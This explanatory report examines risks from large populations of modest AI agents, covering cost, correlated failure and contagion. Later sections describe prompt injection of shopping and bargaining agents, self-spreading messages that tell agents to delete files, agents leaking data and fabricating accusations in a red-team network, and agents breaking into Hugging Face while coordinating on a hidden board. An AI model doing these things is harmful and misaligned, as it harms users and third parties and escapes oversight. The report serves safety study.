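# Risks from large populations of modestly capable AI agents

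## Many modest agents or one superintelligence

Most writing about catastrophic risk from AI concerns a single system more capable than any human. A smaller body of work considers very large numbers of cheap, modestly capable AI agents that share websites, markets and servers and exchange messages. The worry is that such a population could do damage that no agent could do alone, and that testing the agents individually would not reveal this risk.

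### Agents and the people behind them

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to pursue a task over many steps with little human direction. Most current agents are built around a large language model, a program trained to produce text. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, describes the software around the model. Ordinary software called the harness runs a loop. The model writes the next step, such as a web search, a line of code or a payment. The harness carries it out and returns the result to the model, which then writes another step. A further layer, the scaffold, supplies particular tools and a memory. A chatbot that answers one question and stops has no loop, so it is not an agent. This report uses verbs such as "plan" and "collude" to describe patterns of behaviour, without making any claim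 about an inner life.

A trained model is a very large file of numbers. Producing the file is expensive, but a company can then load it onto as many machines as it can pay for, and each machine can serve many tasks at once. If the company starts ten thousand tasks, it has ten thousand agents running on the same model. These agents differ only in their instructions, their tools and the record of what has happened so far. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers can in this way spread the cost of one training run over millions of instances.

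A population is the set of agents active in a shared environment, whoever runs them. N is the number of agents, not the number of models. *SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a review of 197 works on the security of multi-agent systems, likewise treats participants as separate if they can be addressed separately and the output of one can affect another, even when a single model produces the outputs of both.

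One agent may involve several people or organisations. The developer trains the model or builds the product around it. The operator is the person or organisation that starts the agent and could stop it. The user gives it a task, and a third party is anyone else its actions affect. Suppose a travel agency runs a booking agent that a software firm built on a laboratory's model. The laboratory and the software firm are developers, the agency is the operator, the customer is the user, and the hotel whose reservation system the agent queries is a third party. On a home computer, the operator and the user are usually the same person.

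Third parties know little about the agents they deal with. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reviewed public documents on 30 widely used agents as of the end of 2025. Most of the agents did not by default disclose to users or third parties that they were AI. Nearly all ran on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, and developers had published safety evaluations of the agent itself for only four. Operators can stop their own agents, but this does not amount to control over the whole population. Reid and colleagues distinguish deployments that one organisation governs, deployments that several organisations govern under agreed rules, and the open internet, where agents meet with no central authority.

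### The two pictures

In the familiar account of AI risk, a developer trains a single superintelligence, an AI system far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Its goals differ from its developer's, and because it can outplan people, they can neither correct it nor switch it off. Since the danger comes from this one system's abilities and goals, the natural remedy is to measure its abilities and correct its goals before release. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) observe in the Google DeepMind paper *Distributional AGI Safety* that researchers developed most current safety methods with a single powerful entity in mind.

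The alternative to one superintelligence is a group of agents, none of them dangerous alone. Tomašev and colleagues describe one version, which they call patchwork AGI. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a system that can do any task people routinely do. In their example, a group of agents produces a financial report that no member could produce alone. One agent finds the company filings, another extracts the figures, another runs the analysis in code, and a coordinating agent assigns the work and writes the report. If agents could find and hire one another for enough kinds of task, general ability might emerge in a network that nobody designed as a whole. There might be no clear moment when this happened, and no single system for a developer to withhold from release.

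A population of agents could also do harm without becoming collectively more intelligent, just as motorists can cause a traffic jam. The agents could do damage merely by being numerous, by making the same mistake at the same time, or by reacting to one another faster than people can follow. It is disputed whether many modest agents and one superintelligence pose different risks or the same risk in two forms.

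### How modest is modest?

"Modestly capable" is a relative term, because the agents keep improving. In 2025, researchers at SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, still described agents as limited to relatively simple tasks such as managing calendars and booking flights. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, tracks their progress with a "time horizon". This is the length of task, measured in the hours a human expert would need, at which a model succeeds about half the time. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) gave a horizon on software tasks of about five hours for the model Claude Opus 4.5 and about twelve for Opus 4.6, which came out two and a half months later. The second figure is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Still, Cotra had guessed in January that the best model would reach 24 hours by the end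 of the year, and by early March she thought her forecasts were much too conservative.

METR published an update in November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Faisal (2026) in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, the update found that the strongest models now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks they can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The same models are weaker at work that calls for judgement and has no checkable answer. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from the daily work of Epoch AI, a research group, and none met the group's standard for an employee.

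An agent that can program for a day or more without help can still count as modestly capable, because the term means only that no single agent could cause the harm in question. An agent can therefore be modest with respect to one harm and not another. One that can empty a careless person's bank account may be unable to disrupt the banking system, and it is modest only with respect to the banking system. As agents improve, single agents will become able to cause some harms that once required a population. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has written of "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", a phrase that the SIPRI researchers take as their starting point. The term excludes that large population because its members would be more than modestly capable.

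### Three ways to fail and seven reasons

Hammond and 43 co-authors drew up the classification that much of the later literature follows. It begins with three failure modes, which differ in whether the agents share a goal and whether people want them to cooperate.

Miscoordination occurs when agents that have the same goal fail to cooperate. Hammond and colleagues trained one model on American driving rules, under which cars pull to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another on Indian rules, under which they pull to the left. Either rule works if everybody follows it. When the two models shared a road, they failed in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training.

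Conflict is a failure to cooperate among agents whose goals differ but overlap. It leads to outcomes in which at least one agent could have done better without any other doing worse. For example, an AI assistant might reserve a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can decide later. If everyone had such an assistant, restaurants would be fully booked but half empty at dinnertime.

Agents collude when they cooperate in situations where people want them to compete. German petrol stations began widely adopting self-adjusting pricing software in 2017. Margins rose at stations with competitors nearby, apparently because the programs had adapted to one another in a way that kept prices up.

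Behind the failures lie seven risk factors, conditions that make trouble more likely more or less whatever the agents' goals are.

| Risk factor | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Information asymmetries | One agent knows something that another needs to know | Two bargaining agents each hide what they would accept, and a deal that suited both falls through |
| Network effects | Small changes in the agents or their connections change the behaviour of the whole group | A news story loses facts as one model after another rewrites it |
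| Selection pressures | Training, or the choices of users and developers, favour bad traits | Agents scored against their rivals turn spiteful, since a rival's loss counts as a gain |
| Destabilising dynamics | Agents adapt to one another in a loop | Two pricing programs on Amazon, each reacting to the other, took a biology textbook to $24 million in 2011 |
| Commitment and trust | Agents cannot make believable promises, or can make believable threats | Ransomware works better if the victim can be sure that payment will bring the files back |
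| Emergent agency | A group has abilities or goals that no member has | Separate tools for planning research, predicting the properties of molecules and making chemicals could together design a dangerous compound |
| Multi-agent security | Attackers exploit the combination of agents | An attacker divides a job between a strong model with strict safeguards and a weak model with few |

The evidence for these examples varies widely, so the taxonomy is best read as a list of risks to look for. The textbook and petrol price cases really happened, though the software involved was far simpler than a present-day agent. The driving result comes from an experiment with models that are now several generations old. The entry for emergent agency is conjecture, and Hammond and colleagues say they know of no case of it among advanced AI agents. When the Cooperative AI Foundation announced the taxonomy in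 *New Report* (2025), it said that most of these dynamics had not yet emerged.

### A test for population-level risk

Many problems can arise in a population of agents without being caused by the population. A population risk is one that depends on the number or interaction of the agents and would remain even if every agent passed its own safety tests.

Investigators can check whether a failure depends on the number of agents or their interaction by removing the other agents and seeing what remains. Yang and colleagues sort security failures by the result. If a malicious web page tricks an agent into leaking a password, and the agent would have done so whether or not other agents were present, the failure is inherited from the single agent. If the agent also passes the attack on to others, interaction has amplified a failure that was already possible, and it makes sense to attribute only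 the increase to the population. Some failures disappear when the agents are separated, as when several agents pool harmless pieces of text that together form a harmful instruction. Collusion has no single-agent version to measure, so investigators have to compare one group with another.

This distinction partly answers a common doubt. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, includes the comment that multi-agent risks are "more a catalyst of other risks" than a risk of their own. That is a fair description of amplified failures, but not of failures that disappear when the agents are separated.

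The condition about safety tests excludes much of what people fear from large numbers of agents. If a criminal orders ten thousand agents to write fraudulent letters and they comply, the harm is large, but each agent has done something that a test of that agent could have caught. If the fraud is split into tasks that each look innocent, tests of the individual agents could miss it. Hammond and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which Jones and colleagues tried to get models to write code with security holes. Single models succeeded less than 3% of the time. A strong model with strict safeguards and a weaker one with few, each given the part of the work it would do, succeeded 43% of the time. The example is imperfect because the researchers had bypassed the weaker model's safeguards beforehand, so only its lack of skill made it harmless alone.

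*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) treats agents as programs that can request machines, in effect tools, and send one another numbers. A system is unsafe if any agent in it ever requests a machine from a forbidden set. The paper proves that two agents can each be safe on every possible input when alone and yet form an unsafe system together. For example, one agent might work out the number of a forbidden machine but never request anything, while the other requests any machine whose number it receives but receives none when alone. Testing each agent alone could not expose the problem, because it arises only when they are combined. The proof shows that such pairs exist, but not how common they are. The paper also remarks that a collection of agents, taken as a whole, is just a bigger agent, which counts against drawing a sharp line between many agents and one.

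*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) goes further and claims that the dynamics of multi-agent systems "cannot be predicted from single-agent safety evaluations". This seems too strong as a general rule. An evaluator who saw one assistant reserve a table at every restaurant in town could guess that a thousand such assistants would make it hard for other diners to get a table. But the evaluator may not mark the assistant down for this behavior, because it served its user well.

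Whether an agent's safety tests miss these failures also depends on what the tests are. Evaluators now usually test each agent alone, but testing it among thousands of others before release might catch some of the failures. Such trials need agents from competing laboratories in one place, and the SIPRI researchers found no framework that requires or even enables laboratories to arrange this.

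## How many agents there are and what limits their number

Nobody keeps a register of AI agents, and it is not obvious what one would list. A company may set up an agent that processes an invoice and then sits idle until the next one arrives. A programmer may start twenty agents and close them all within a few hours. Some published figures count the agents that people have set up, while others count the agents running at one moment. The number running matters more for population risk, since an idle agent uses no server time and passes on no mistakes.

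### Counts and forecasts

The most widely quoted forecast is 1.3 billion agents by 2028, which the market research firm IDC published in May 2025 in a short paper sponsored by Microsoft. Microsoft sells tools for building agents, and it repeated the forecast that November when it launched Agent 365, a product for keeping track of them. People usually quote the number without saying what counts as an agent or how IDC made the forecast. It may turn out to be right, but it is weak evidence of how many agents there will be.

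Web traffic is easier to measure, though it is a poor guide to the number of agents. Imperva, which sells software that blocks bots, put automated traffic at 51% of all web traffic in 2024 in its *2025 Bad Bot Report*. That share includes search-engine crawlers and simple scripts. Cloudflare, which also sells bot protection, reported in *The 2025 Cloudflare Radar Year in Review* that visits AI services make to web pages in response to user requests grew more than fifteenfold during 2025. But those visits include pages fetched by ordinary chatbots, and a single agent may fetch thousands of pages.

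A sounder approach is to estimate how many agents the world's chips could run. Li and Bye (2026) did this in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, written for Epoch AI, which does not sell agents. They counted each continuously running session of a model like those behind the programming tools Claude Code and Codex as one agent. AI chips need a type of fast memory that is in short supply, so Li and Bye used projected shipments of that memory from 2025 through 2027 to estimate how many chips manufacturers could make. They multiplied that by the number of sessions each chip could serve and got tens to hundreds of millions of agents running the most capable models, or about 1.9 billion running DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper Chinese model. Because agents can run around the clock, 1.9 billion of them would work as many hours as 8 billion full-time workers.

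These capacity estimates assume that every chip runs agents, but companies also use chips to train models and answer ordinary chatbot questions. In a separate revenue calculation, Li and Bye assumed that only 20% of the computing power would serve paying customers. Applying that share to the 1.9 billion cheap agents would leave about 380 million. Delays in building data centres could lower the number further. The 1.9 billion estimate and IDC's 1.3 billion are close but don't confirm each other, because the first is the number of agents that hardware could support and the second is the number that customers are expected to adopt.

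The world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, according to *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li, November 2026), which combined chip sales with measurements of how well each chip serves agents. At that rate, the number of agents the world could run doubles about every five and a half months. Raw computing power grew only 2.6-fold over the same year. Agent capacity grew faster because newer chips are better suited to running agents, beyond being faster at arithmetic.

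The best-documented large group of agents running together on one task had about 10,000 members. Live Science (2026) reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* that OpenAI ran them on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and that they found a solution in 88 hours. If all of them worked throughout, the run took 880,000 agent-hours, or about 440 working years for one person. The population was large but controlled, since OpenAI ran all the agents and could have stopped them.

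Reid and colleagues interviewed people at online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and start-ups in mid-2026. These organisations had many agents but rarely connected them on purpose. The main exception was programming, where one agent would start several other agents to handle parts of a task. Agents belonging to different employees also came into contact by accident, in shared documents, calendars and code.

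### What an agent costs to run

Companies charge for models by the token, a word or piece of a word. More than half of an agent's bill is for the tokens it reads rather than those it writes, because at every step the model has to process the record of the task so far, and that record keeps growing.

Artificial Analysis runs a hardware test in which chips replay recorded sessions of programming agents, which provides realistic figures. Its *AA-AgentPerf Methodology* gives an average input of about 27,000 tokens per request and a typical wait of one second while a tool runs. Outputs vary a great deal but are often only a few hundred tokens, according to its *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026). If an agent writes 300 tokens per request at 30 tokens a second, the writing takes ten seconds. With one more second for the tool and one for the model to begin its reply, each request takes 12 seconds,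 so the agent makes 300 requests an hour.

Most of the input is text that the model has already processed. Providers cache the results and charge much less to reuse them. A sample of 500 sessions from the test contains 18,997 requests, or 38 per session. If a session's record grows steadily over those 38 requests and averages 27,000 tokens, each request adds a little over 1,000 new tokens, so about 95% of the input can come from the cache.

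DeepSeek V4.1 Flash is one example of a cheap model, and anyone can download it. Yotta Labs' *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash Pricing* (2026) lists its October rates, which double at peak times.

| One agent for one hour, off-peak | Tokens | Price per million | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input from the cache | 7.7 million | $0.003 | $0.023 |
| New input | 0.4 million | $0.15 | $0.061 |
| Output | 0.09 million | $0.60 | $0.054 |
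| Total | 8.2 million | | $0.138 |

Running one agent for an hour costs about 14 cents at off-peak rates, so running a million for a day costs about $3.3 million. DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing* page lists seven peak hours on weekdays, which raise the daily cost to about $4.3 million. Few organisations would spend that much every day, but a small company or a criminal gang could afford to run ten thousand agents for a day, which costs about $33,000.

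For a given model, the cost of an agent-hour depends most on how much of the input comes from the cache. With no cached input, an agent-hour would cost $1.27, about nine times as much. Doubling the amount the agent writes in an hour, with the input unchanged, would add only about five cents. Operators therefore have a strong reason to run agents in long unbroken sessions that begin with the same instructions, so that more of the input can be cached.

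The choice of model affects cost even more. In May 2026, output from GPT-5.5, then one of OpenAI's strongest models, cost about $30 per million tokens, fifty times the price of V4.1 Flash. If its input also cost fifty times as much, an agent-hour would cost about $7, and running a million agents for a day would cost about $165 million. V4.1 Flash is also less capable. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands into a computer, it scores 31.2, against 57.9 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to DataNorth's *DeepSeek releases DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*. For now, then, only modestly capable agents are cheap enough to run in enormous numbers.

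### Chips, power, demand and attention

Running a million agents at once would require enough chips as well as enough money. NVIDIA, which makes the chips and so has an interest in impressive results, reports from the hardware test that one GB300 chip can serve 57.5 agents running DeepSeek V4 Pro. At that rate, a million agents would need about 17,400 chips. According to Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), NVIDIA had sold 3.4 million GB300 and closely related GB200 chips by the end of 2025. A million agents would occupy about half of one percent of them.

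Electricity is also a minor obstacle at this scale. NVIDIA puts the capacity of the same system at 61,400 agents per megawatt, or about 16 watts per agent, roughly what a bright LED bulb uses. At ten cents a kilowatt-hour, power for a million agents would cost about $39,000 a day, around one percent of the bill calculated above. These figures exclude cooling, networking and ordinary processors, because Artificial Analysis measures only the power that the AI chips draw. Power does become a limit at the top of the forecasts. At the same efficiency, 1.9 billion agents would need about 31 gigawatts for their chips alone, about the output of thirty large nuclear reactors.

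How many agents a chip can serve also depends on how much input each agent has to keep in memory. Epoch AI estimated how many tokens a second the GB200 and GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025 could produce with Kimi K2.6, another large downloadable model. With 25,000 tokens of input per request, the estimate was about 6 billion tokens a second, enough for some 170 million agents at 35 tokens a second each. With 128,000 tokens of input, it was 500 million, enough for only 14 million agents. Longer inputs take up more memory, and the chips spend more time moving that data. As agents take on longer tasks, the same hardware will therefore support fewer of them, unless engineers find ways to reduce how much each agent must keep in memory.

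It is unclear whether demand for computing power will exceed supply or fall short of it. In May Epoch AI thought a shortage was likely, because world capacity was growing about 3.4-fold a year while rough indicators of demand, such as the number of tokens Google processed, were growing about tenfold. By October Li and Bye were also considering a glut. On their main estimate, the chips made through 2027 would have to earn between $2.6 trillion and $5.3 trillion a year at current prices. Even if the leading developers' revenue kept growing fivefold every year, it would reach only about $1 trillion by the end of 2027. A glut would give the owners of computing power reason to rent it out cheaply. For population risk this would be worse than a shortage, since agents could then be put to uses that would not be worth the money at higher prices.

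Human attention currently limits the number of agents more than hardware does. Jellyfish Research's *Measuring AI Agent Concurrency* examined a month of Claude Code activity and found that 84% of users never ran more than two agents at a time. The researchers had expected more people to run three or four. The data cover a single tool and count sessions, so they may miss workers that an agent starts within its own session. Still, the finding fits everyday experience, because someone has to take the time to read what the agents produce.

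This limit weakens when a machine can check the work. A computer could verify the Navier–Stokes proof, so OpenAI's staff did not have to read everything that 10,000 agents had written. The limit does not apply to operators who do not care about quality, such as spammers, and it would not restrain agents that multiplied without an operator's consent.

Suppliers can also limit how many agents a customer runs. Before it cut prices in September, DeepSeek allowed at most 2,500 simultaneous requests to its Flash model. A customer who wanted a million agents would have had to spread them over hundreds of accounts, which a watchful supplier might notice. But anyone with enough chips can download the model and run it without such a cap.

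### An economy of agents

Once many agents can spend money, they begin to form an economy. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev et al., 2025), an earlier Google DeepMind paper, describes this possibility as a "sandbox economy", after the programmer's term for an enclosed space where software can run without damaging anything outside. The paper classifies such economies in two ways.

Agent economies differ in their origin and in how permeable their border with the human economy is. People may build one on purpose, with rules about who may trade and what happens when a deal goes wrong, or one may arise spontaneously as companies release agents for their own reasons and the agents start dealing with one another. Agents behind an impermeable border might trade computing time for a currency that nobody can exchange for dollars, while a permeable border lets an agent pay a hotel, hire a person or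 sell shares.

The border between the agent economy and the human economy matters because losses can cross it. Suppose that ten thousand purchasing agents misread the same notice and all order the same part. If they are using company credit cards rather than play money, a factory receives orders it cannot fill, and its other customers pay more or go without. Tomašev and colleagues compare the danger to the "flash crashes" of financial markets, in which trading programs react to one another and prices collapse within minutes. They also expect inequality to cross the border, since people with better agents would get better bargains.

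In their view, the world is heading for the combination that is hardest to manage: an economy that arises spontaneously and has a highly permeable border. Commercial incentives support this view, because a shopping agent that cannot spend real money is not much use, and no company gains by waiting for others to agree on rules. The interviews by Reid and colleagues suggest that the process is at an early stage, since most businesses still limit public-facing agents to narrow, closely guarded tasks.

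Tomašev and colleagues want people to design these markets before they develop on their own. They propose giving every user's agent the same initial budget in an artificial currency and letting the agents bid for scarce resources, so that rich users cannot outbid poor ones just by having more money. They also propose credentials that let an agent prove whom it represents. Such rules would be easiest to enforce in a market that is fairly closed off from the outside economy. But an agent might do better outside, where its user can spend real money, and the proposals depend on enough people having a reason to stay in.

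### Agents trading in a simulated market

Microsoft researchers created a designed and sealed agent economy, *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025). In this simulated market, some agents acted for customers and others for businesses such as restaurants and builders. A customer's agent searched for suitable businesses, exchanged messages with them and paid for an order. The researchers had invented the customers, businesses and money, so they knew which purchase would have suited each customer best.

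The strongest models came close to the best possible result, but only when the search tool had already found the right businesses. They did worse as the market grew. All the models tended to accept the first offer they received, which made replying quickly worth ten to thirty times as much to a business as offering better quality. In a real market, businesses would soon discover this and compete to reply first.

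Some businesses in the simulation tried to manipulate the customers' agents, including by prompt injection, which hides instructions to an agent in text it has to read. Huang, Payne and colleagues (2026) recount in *Whimsical Strategies Break AI Agents* that smaller models such as GPT-4o and Qwen3-4b were highly vulnerable, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 was nearly immune. The cheap agents that operators can afford in the largest numbers may therefore also be the easiest to manipulate, although all three models are now old.

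Huang and colleagues reduced the market to one buyer and one seller for their own experiment. The seller had ten coffee beans, which it valued at $4 each, and the buyer had $30 and valued each bean at $8, so any price between $4 and $8 left both better off. When two copies of GPT-5.1 bargained a thousand times without special instructions, every deal fell in that range. The researchers then used a model to turn 2,500 Wikipedia articles into about 30,000 bargaining tactics, many of them absurd. Sellers that had resisted plain threats sometimes sold at a loss to buyers that cited a "Geneva Coffee Convention" or said their payment software could not go above $2 a bean.

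Neither experiment shows what would happen in a market with real money. The simulated businesses had no regular customers to lose, and nobody could complain to a bank or a court. Companies can also put ordinary software around an agent, and a single line of code that refuses any price below cost would have blocked all the coffee tactics. The researchers also did not set out to learn whether sellers' agents would fix prices among themselves. The coffee experiment does show that a model can bargain sensibly a thousand times in a row and still have weaknesses its testers did not think to look for. A buyer who finds a story that works on one seller can try it the same day on every other seller running the same model.

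## How similar agents fail together and pass errors on

The coffee sellers that accepted a loss all had the same weakness because they were copies of one model. Errors can also spread from one agent to others. These two problems call for different remedies, though it can be hard to tell afterwards which one caused a failure.

### The effective number of independent agents

Suppose a thousand agents each make a certain mistake on 1% of occasions, so that on average ten of them make it on any given occasion. If their errors are independent, the number stays fairly close to ten, and all thousand will practically never err together. If the agents are perfect copies in identical circumstances, they all err together on 1% of occasions and none err on the rest. Tests of single agents would show the same 1% error rate in both cases.

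Correlated failure is many agents making the same mistake at the same time because they share a model, a prompt or a source of information. The correlation between two agents' errors, r, is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if the agents always err together. If one agent's error has variance σ², the average error of N independent agents has variance σ²/N. When the correlation between pairs averages r, the variance grows to (σ²/N)(1 + (N − 1)r). A smaller group of fully independent agents would have the same variance, and the size of that group is the effective number of independent agents:

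N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)r)

With N = 1,000 and r = 0.1, the effective number is 1,000/100.9, or about 10. Adding agents hardly raises this number because it can never exceed 1/r, so a million agents with the same correlation also have an effective number of about 10.

The formula describes how reliable an average is, but how often all the agents fail at once depends on where the correlation comes from. Suppose that on one occasion in ten, all thousand agents copy their answer from the same web page, and that otherwise they work independently. This gives a correlation of 0.1. If the page is also wrong 1% of the time, all thousand agents err together on about one occasion in a thousand. Agents that handle a thousand occasions a day would all err together roughly once a day.

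### Agents that choose alike

Agents running on the same model can make surprisingly similar choices. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment by the company's Frontier Red Team in which 30 agents came online at the same moment to build a computer game. Each had to name its branch, a separate line of work on the shared code, and 18 chose "mvp-game-loop". Two agents picked at random from the 30 would have had at least a 35% chance of choosing the same name, although they could have chosen almost any name.

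In several runs of a writers' workshop with no set subject, agents called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When another group was told to build something impressive, over half of the agents made one of two kinds of program. Those with similar projects ran into similar failures, even though they could have warned one another.

Agents also played a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting but everyone loses if all defect. Although they could talk to one another, they all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time, which sharply reduced their total reward. Agents that make similar choices can also overload a shared server or keep prices identical.

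These examples are anecdotes, and Anthropic doesn't report how often most of them occurred. It expects more variety outside the laboratory, where agents have different histories and don't all run on Claude. But operators save money by starting many agents with the same long instructions, which the provider can cache. The cheapest large populations may therefore be much like the experimental ones.

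### Groups that agree on the wrong answer

Anthropic tested whether discussion corrects individual errors, using "hidden profile" tasks, which psychologists have long used on people. Four agents discussed a choice between two options, such as two job candidates, and then voted. The facts they all knew favoured the worse option, but each agent also knew facts that the others didn't, and together these favoured the better one.

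Groups running on Mythos 5, the strongest model tested, chose the better option about 85% of the time. Groups running on the other models chose it only 17% to 36% of the time, less often than if they had tossed a coin. A single agent that had all the facts was right nearly every time, so the groups failed at sharing and weighing what their members knew. Human groups have the same trouble, but better models may reduce it, since Mythos 5 did so much better than the rest.

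Groups can also acquire a bias that their members do not show when tested alone. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) had pairs of agents each choose a letter. A pair won points if the letters matched and lost points if they did not. The agents remembered only their last few rounds and did not know that they belonged to a population. Even so, groups of 24 settled on one letter, usually within 15 rounds, and groups of 200 also settled on one.

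When the choice was between Q and M, new agents running on Llama 3.1 picked M 50.8% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. By their third turn, the figure was 56.3%. The bias came from how the model handled mixed experience. An agent that had played M against Q and then Q against M picked M next 85% of the time, but when the order was reversed, it picked Q only 45% of the time. The bias reinforced itself because the more agents played M, the more often M succeeded. Tests of new agents would have missed this bias, though tests of single agents with invented histories could have found it if someone had thought to try those histories.

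Flint Ashery and colleagues then added agents that always played the losing letter. In one model's population of 48, a single such agent, or 2%, was enough to overturn an established convention. With another model, it took 67%. In a comparable experiment with people, the threshold was about 25%.

Tanaka (2026), in *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?*, worked out when luck decides such a contest and when bias does. In Tanaka's mathematical model, a speaker picks a word at random according to its current leaning. The listener then moves its own leaning a fraction α of the way towards what it heard, so one agent's arbitrary pick becomes the next agent's evidence. If speakers have a slight tilt h towards one of two words and send m words at a time, the favoured word wins with a probability of about

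1 / (1 + e^(−Γ)), where Γ = mNh/α.

With m = 1, α = 0.2 and h = 0.01, an undecided speaker picks the favoured word 50.25% of the time. This bias is so small that a tester would need more than 300,000 trials to have a good chance of detecting it. Yet the favoured word wins about 60% of the time in a group of 8 and more than 99% of the time in a group of 100.

Experiments with GPT-4o showed the same pattern. Groups of 8 choosing between "Dog" and "Cat" sometimes settled on one and sometimes on the other, while populations of 800 consistently chose "Cat". In a larger population, the agents' bias determines the outcome rather than chance. Tanaka points out that agreement among agents is therefore not by itself evidence that they have reasoned well. The agents were choosing between harmless letters and animal names, so the results may not hold for questions with real stakes.

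### When an outbreak grows

An error that spreads from agent to agent can be modelled as a branching process, in which each affected agent passes the error to R others on average. If R is below 1, every outbreak dies out, and its average size, including the first agent, is 1 + R + R² + … = 1/(1 − R). At R = 0.8, that is 5 agents.

When R is above 1, an outbreak may grow without limit, but it may also die out early by chance. Suppose the number of agents that each affected agent passes the error to follows a Poisson distribution with mean R. The outbreak dies out only if every branch does, so the probability q that it dies out satisfies q = e^(−R(1 − q)). For R = 1.2, q is about 0.69, which leaves a 31% chance of a large outbreak.

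| R | Average number of agents affected | Chance of a large outbreak |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 0 |
| 1.2 | no limit | 31% |
| 1.5 | no limit | 58% |
| 2 | no limit | 80% |

How fast an error spreads depends partly on R, the number of other agents that an affected agent contacts multiplied by the chance that each contact passes the error on. If R is 2 and the error takes five minutes to pass from one agent to the next, an outbreak that starts with one agent would reach about 2,000 agents on average within 50 minutes. In a finite population, growth slows as fewer unaffected agents remain. An operator can lower R by limiting contacts or by making agents harder to persuade.

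### Tests of contagion

Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) describes staged attacks on a live internal network of more than 100 agents. Each agent acted for a person and became active every few minutes to post in forums, send messages or trade. In one test, a single malicious message passed through all six agents in a group. Each disclosed private data and forwarded the message, which circulated for more than twelve minutes until the agents reached their activity limits. Each agent forwarded it to only one other, so R was about 1 and the number of copies did not grow. It could have grown if each agent had forwarded the message to two others.

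In another test, researchers planted a false accusation against one agent. In response, 42 agents posted 299 comments, and some of these agents made up supporting evidence. Other agents tried to verify a false claim but were misled because the attacker controlled the accounts they consulted. A small fraction of the agents adopted security habits that limited the attacks' spread.

According to Microsoft Research, tests of isolated agents cannot reproduce any of these attacks. That is true of the accusation, which needed many agents, but less true of the circulating message, where the network amplified a weakness that each agent already had. A test of one agent could show whether it gives private data to a stranger.

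Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Viruses*, developed messages that spread between agents by having a model rewrite them over several generations and keeping the versions that spread best. Some messages promoted a belief, such as a love of whales or the supremacy of AI, while others told agents to do something, such as delete a user's files. In the main test of long-distance spread, an affected agent talked briefly with a new one. The record of the conversation then disappeared and only the agents' files remained, so a message survived only if the new agent had written it down.

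Messages spread most when agents stored them in a file of standing instructions that they read each time they became active. Agents that kept an action message there passed it on in 55% of meetings, compared with 17% for agents that stored it elsewhere. At 55%, an affected agent that meets two others passes the message to more than one of them on average, so R is above 1. Many of the beliefs became garbled as they spread, however. After passing through several agents, one message about American dominance had become a remark about relying on Linux computers. Messages that included an instruction to copy them word for word lasted better.

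A short warning about ideas that spread themselves made agents almost completely immune, and it still worked when the researchers bred new messages to overcome it. Some warned agents even persuaded affected ones to remove the message. The researchers also built a copy of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, but their messages didn't spread there until the researchers added conventional malicious software. On the real Moltbook, they found several attempts to spread such messages, but none was very successful. Papadopoulos and colleagues call the risk "real but currently limited".

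That verdict seems fair for messages that openly ask agents to copy them. The researchers bred the messages mainly on two smaller models, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, and a skilled attacker might do better. An ordinary false claim is also harder to warn against, because it does not look like an attack. *When Agents "Misremember" Collectively* (2026) studies false memories that spread through a group, and one of its proposed defences is to instruct each agent to rely on its own knowledge and justify any departure from it. That might stop a false memory, but it would be bad advice in a hidden-profile task, where other agents hold the deciding facts. As Anthropic observes, simply making agents more or less trusting fixes one problem but worsens the other.

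An incident in 2026 shows how hard it can be to tell whether agents misbehave because they influence one another or because they are alike. OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking skill broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They left messages for one another on a hidden board, and one agent cited "peers doing it" in its written reasoning as a reason to continue, which suggests influence. However, Anderson notes in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that an agent was unlikely to find the board unless it was already looking for ways to cheat. The agents may all have been willing to cheat, with the board providing encouragement and working techniques. OpenAI had also switched off its monitoring for the test and used models with weakened refusals, so the case is a poor guide to ordinary use. Running the same agents without access to the board would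 help to show how much it contributed.

### The flash crash of 2010

The best-studied failure of interacting programs is the crash of 6 May 2010, when American share prices collapsed and largely recovered in little more than half an hour. The Dow Jones index fell by nearly 1,000 points, and about $1 trillion of market value briefly vanished (CNNMoney, 2010).

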